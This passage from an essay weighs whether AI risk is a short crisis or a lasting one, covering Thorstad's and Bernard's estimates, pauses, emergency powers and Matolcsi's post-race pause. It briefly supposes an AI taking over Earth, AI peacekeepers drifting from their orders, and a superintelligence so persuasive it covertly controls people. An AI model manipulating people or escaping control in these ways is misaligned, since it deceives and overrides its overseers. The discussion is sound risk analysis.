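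Rethink Priorities concludes that a minuscule chance of one scenario can't outweigh the rest, because the value is finite in all 20. This doesn't follow, because a finite value can be large enough to outweigh the rest even when its chance is minuscule, as the one-in-a-billion example shows. A comment under the post, *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, also explains how uncertainty can make the average infinite. Suppose the later risk is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 1% a century. The value of the safe future is finite at every risk above zero, but it grows so quickly as the risk approaches zero that the average is infinite.

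People who find it unreasonable to stake everything on such averages can reject the method, but then they have to say which small chances of a huge benefit they would ignore.

### AI as the way out

Thorstad examines several reasons for expecting the danger to fall, and doubts all of them. One is that a united humanity would take extinction more seriously than any single country does. But at least two countries already contain more than 15% of the world's people, and many others have a few percent. By his reckoning, uniting them would make each government care about at most 20 times as many people, far short of the reduction in risk that the argument needs. He also doubts that colonies on Mars would survive a machine that had taken over the Earth, or that societies will buy enough safety as they get richer.

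He does not assess the argument that matters most here, which is that AI might end the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every danger. He mentions it in a footnote to *High risk, low reward* but says the question is too difficult to settle in a paper of that length. In reply to readers, he has said that if the other arguments fail, being right about AI becomes more important. His calculations therefore show how much depends on the time of perils ending, but they don't show that AI won't end it.

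David Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, a report for Rethink Priorities, took up the question Thorstad left open. He listed 18 claims that someone might need to believe to think AI makes this the decisive moment. Some concern the danger today, such as that safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI. Others concern how that danger could end, namely that safe AI can deal with every other threat, stops anyone from building dangerous AI later, stays safe indefinitely and never comes under a malicious person's control. The rest concern how good the future would be and how to value it.

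If all 18 claims were necessary and independent, and each had a 50% chance of being true, the whole argument would have a 0.0004% chance of being right. With 75% for each, Rethink Priorities gets 0.56%, and with 90% the chance would be 15%. In Thorstad's example, the work is worth 0.1v anyway. Using those three figures as the chance that the danger lasts two centuries adds about 0.0006v, 0.9v and 24v respectively. Small differences in confidence about each claim can therefore determine whether the distant future matters to the calculation.

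Bernard warns against taking these numbers seriously. Some of the claims may be unnecessary, and many are related, since an AI capable of preventing engineered plagues would probably also be good at stopping dangerous AI. Multiplying many probabilities together nearly always gives a small result, even for things that happen. He still thinks it reasonable to give the strong version of the argument a low probability.

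An endless race affects some of the 18 claims more than others. Keeping every AI system out of malicious hands becomes harder when the systems have many owners, and the claim that safe AI stops dangerous AI has the same problem as Shulman's sixth reason. Someone who expects the race to last forever should therefore be especially doubtful that safe AI would end the danger.

### Measures for a short crisis and a long one

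The same doubt affects practical decisions. A government that expects three dangerous years can reasonably adopt policies that would be ruinous if it had to continue them for 50 years.

| Measure | If the danger ends within a few years | If it has no known end |
|---|---|---|
| A sprint to win | May decide who controls the most powerful AI | Somebody has to sprint again each time the lead narrows |
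| Emergency powers | Let a government act quickly | Become the normal way of governing |
| Spending down reserves | Pays for work when it matters most | Leaves too little for later dangers |
| A pause of a year or two | Gives researchers time before the decisive step | Helps later only if what they learn carries over |
| Standing inspection | May start too late | Can catch breaches for as long as it lasts |
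| Incident reporting | Produces few lessons in time | Builds up a record that every developer can use |
| Defences, such as air filters and secure software | Help if they are ready | Protect against many later threats if people maintain them |
| Institutions that keep lessons | Have little time to prove useful | Stop each generation from repeating old accidents |

A sprint usually means accepting more danger in exchange for a lead. Suppose cutting corners raises the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1% to 2%. Doing so for two years lowers the chance of survival by about two percentage points, which might be worth it to keep a cruel government from winning. If the lead never becomes permanent and the developers keep cutting corners for 50 years, the chance of surviving that period is 36% instead of 61%.

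A charitable fund with $1 billion for AI safety faces a similar choice. It can spend $200 million a year and run out of money in five years, or, if it earns 4% a year after inflation, spend $40 million a year indefinitely. Staff and public patience can run out too. People will work through weekends for a few months during an emergency, but an inspection agency that always requires this will lose its best inspectors.

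Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* defines a measure's *persistence* as how long it keeps working. One example is a law limiting computing power for AI that the next government repeals after five years. At the other extreme, a shield in space might protect the Earth from asteroids for thousands of years. Earlier versions of the model counted time only in centuries, so they couldn't represent the difference between a law that lasts five years and one that lasts fifty.

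A law's benefit can depend heavily on how long it lasts. A 20% risk over a century is about 0.22% a year. If a law halves that annual risk for five years, the chance of surviving the century rises from 80% to 80.4%. If it lasts 50 years, the chance is 84.6%, and if it lasts the whole century, 89.4%. Rethink Priorities finds that extending a measure's life helps most when the measure would otherwise be brief. It also cautions that the most valuable cases require effects to last longer than may be plausible.

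Lasting measures also work well in a short crisis, provided they begin in time. In Thorstad's model, a measure that works throughout a two-century danger is worth about twice as much as one that works only in the first century. If the danger is permanent, a measure that lasts as long as the danger is worth more than five times as much. But an international inspectorate that takes six years to set up would be useless in a crisis that ended after three, and only quicker measures might be available.

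The sensible response is to prepare for both a short crisis and a lasting danger, but people with different priorities will disagree about how much effort to put into each. Someone who cares mostly about the very distant future may work on the short crisis even if it is unlikely, because their work would protect far more of that future if the crisis is short. Someone who cares mainly about the safety of people alive today and their children has no such reason, and should put more into whatever reduces the danger over the next several decades.

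### What a short delay buys

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year and will never change, and every developer stops for a year in which there is no danger. When they start again, the risk is still 1% a year, so the expected time to catastrophe has risen only from 100 years to 101. An extra year of life for the whole world is worth having, but it doesn't solve the problem. If existing systems stay dangerous during the pause, the world may not gain even that year.

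A delay is worth much more if the danger will end on a fixed date. Suppose the hazard is 2% a year, and in ten years new defences will make everyone safe whether or not AI has advanced. Humanity then has an 82% chance of surviving until the defences arrive. A two-year pause, if there is no danger during it, removes two of the ten dangerous years and raises the chance to 85%. But if the defences depend on the AI work that the pause stops, all ten dangerous years are still ahead after the pause.

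Researchers can also use the time to make the next step safer, as in Gan's scenario. If the steps never end, the value of this work depends on whether it applies to later ones. Suppose each year's new systems carry a 1% risk. Halving the risk from one year's systems adds about six months to humanity's expected survival, while cutting the risk from every future year's systems by a tenth adds 11 years. A pause is therefore worth far more if engineers use it to find a way of testing that also works for later models than if they only patch a single model.

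People disagree about how much researchers could learn during a pause. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from 2023, compares a pause to the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and mostly did theoretical work and small experiments. The comparison is weaker now, because researchers who stopped building new models today would still have very capable ones to study and plenty of behaviour to explain from the incidents of 2026. But they might run out of things to learn from old models after a few years, so the essay's argument is stronger against a long pause than a short one.

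Pauses may also get harder to repeat. Voters who accept a costly halt because politicians call the next two years decisive will be less willing to accept another if the danger remains after those two years. In a long race, it may be better to describe a pause as a routine precaution, like grounding an aircraft after a fault, than as a last chance to save the world.

### Powers that outlast the emergency

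The Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies but limited them to six months. In 82 BC Sulla took the office without a time limit, and in 44 BC Caesar took it for life. The officers who seized power in Syria in 1963 declared a state of emergency that lasted 48 years.

A government afraid of losing an AI race might take over the leading companies, keep their work secret and give a few officials control of the strongest models. If it promised to return these powers once the danger had passed, and the danger never passed, it would never have to return them. Suppose officials with such powers have a 1% chance each year of making their rule permanent. The total chance is about 2% over a two-year crisis but 39% over 50 years, which could be a worse risk than the one the powers were meant to reduce.

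An end date on emergency powers helps because supporters then have to win a vote to keep them, instead of opponents having to win one to remove them. But renewal can become a habit, as it has with the national emergency over Iran, which American presidents have been renewing since 1979. A better rule might require a larger majority for each renewal and give outsiders access to the officials' records, so that the public could judge whether the emergency had become an excuse. A government that needs a power for decades should put it into ordinary law, where courts and elections can limit it.

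### Whether planning for a long race prolongs it

Preparing for a race without end may make one more likely. Companies that sell defences, agencies that run inspections and officials who manage the rivalry would have reasons to keep the race going. Diplomats who thought a settlement impossible might stop trying for one. Expectations also matter in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where between the two cutoffs each company races only if it expects the other to.

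This is a serious objection, but its force depends on how much the planning reduces the danger in the meantime. Suppose each year there is a 4% chance of a settlement that ends the danger and a 1% chance of catastrophe. Catastrophe then comes first one time in five. If planning for a long race halves the yearly chance of catastrophe but reduces the yearly chance of settlement to 3%, catastrophe comes first one time in seven. In this example, the planning does harm only if it reduces the yearly chance of settlement below 2%.

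Some of the measures should make a settlement more likely anyway. Inspectors who have spent ten years checking each other's data centres know how to verify a stricter treaty, and a shared record of incidents could persuade both sides that they face the same danger. Defences that each country can use without threatening the other also make disarming less frightening. Building more weapons, or teaching the public that the rival can never be trusted, would have the opposite effect.

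Expecting the race to end early is also dangerous. A government that believes whoever is ahead in two years will rule forever has an excuse to take almost any risk. It has more reason to hold something back for later if it believes the race can go on for decades.

### A pause after the race is over

Even if one side wins or the rivals unite, most of the AI transition may still lie ahead. For that situation, Matolcsi proposes a long pause once somebody has a monopoly of force. With no competitor left to fear, the winner would no longer have its strongest justification for hurrying.

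His main argument is that keeping the peace is a much easier job for AI than designing superintelligence. Many AI systems, each about as able and well-meaning as an ordinary AI researcher, might watch for forbidden weapons and stop anyone from building stronger AI. He compares them to a billion copies of a trustworthy person with limited orders. Superintelligence would require each generation of AI to build a wiser and more capable one, perhaps until people could no longer understand what the AI was thinking. If such an AI understood human minds very well, it might be so persuasive that nobody could tell whether it was advising people or controlling them.

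Matolcsi would give people generations to prepare. Children would grow up in a richer world, and later generations might cautiously use genetic engineering to become wiser, or eventually merge with machines. To prevent permanent stagnation, he would schedule the next large step in AI for 100 years later by default. He would also send the first ship to colonise another star system after 200 years. Either date would hold unless 80% of the population voted against it.

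The dates would be only as reliable as whoever held the monopoly on force. An unchallenged ruler could postpone the next step forever, or take it early in secret. One reader expected such stagnation if today's political leaders or the heads of AI companies were in charge, and would rather trust a thoughtful AI. Matolcsi fears that the winners' AI advisers would repeat their makers' enthusiasm for building more, and so might push the winners to carry on too soon.

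The AI peacekeepers could also change in unintended ways over a century. Matolcsi answers that if they couldn't keep to a narrow job for that long, they could hardly have been trusted to design a superintelligence. That is a good reason not to give them the harder task, but it doesn't make the pause safe. Suppose the next step would have a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe if people took it now and a 10% chance after a century of preparation. Waiting lowers the total risk only if the yearly risk of tyranny, rebellion or malfunction during the pause is below about 0.12%.

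Others object that the pause would come too late. People who want to wait until AI reaches human level argue that it won't be catastrophically dangerous before then and that it could help with safety research. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, thinks that stopping now, though already hard, would be easier, because by then companies and armies will probably depend more on AI and more people will profit from the next step. Matolcsi agrees that an earlier pause would be better and offers his proposal as a fallback in case the world fails to stop sooner.

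If the pause held, its end would depend on people who haven't been born yet. Matolcsi accepts that they might never feel ready to build superintelligence, and thinks that perhaps they shouldn't then. AI at about the level of the best human experts, plus a few stronger systems for narrow tasks such as designing spacecraft, might be enough for a future nearly as good as any other.
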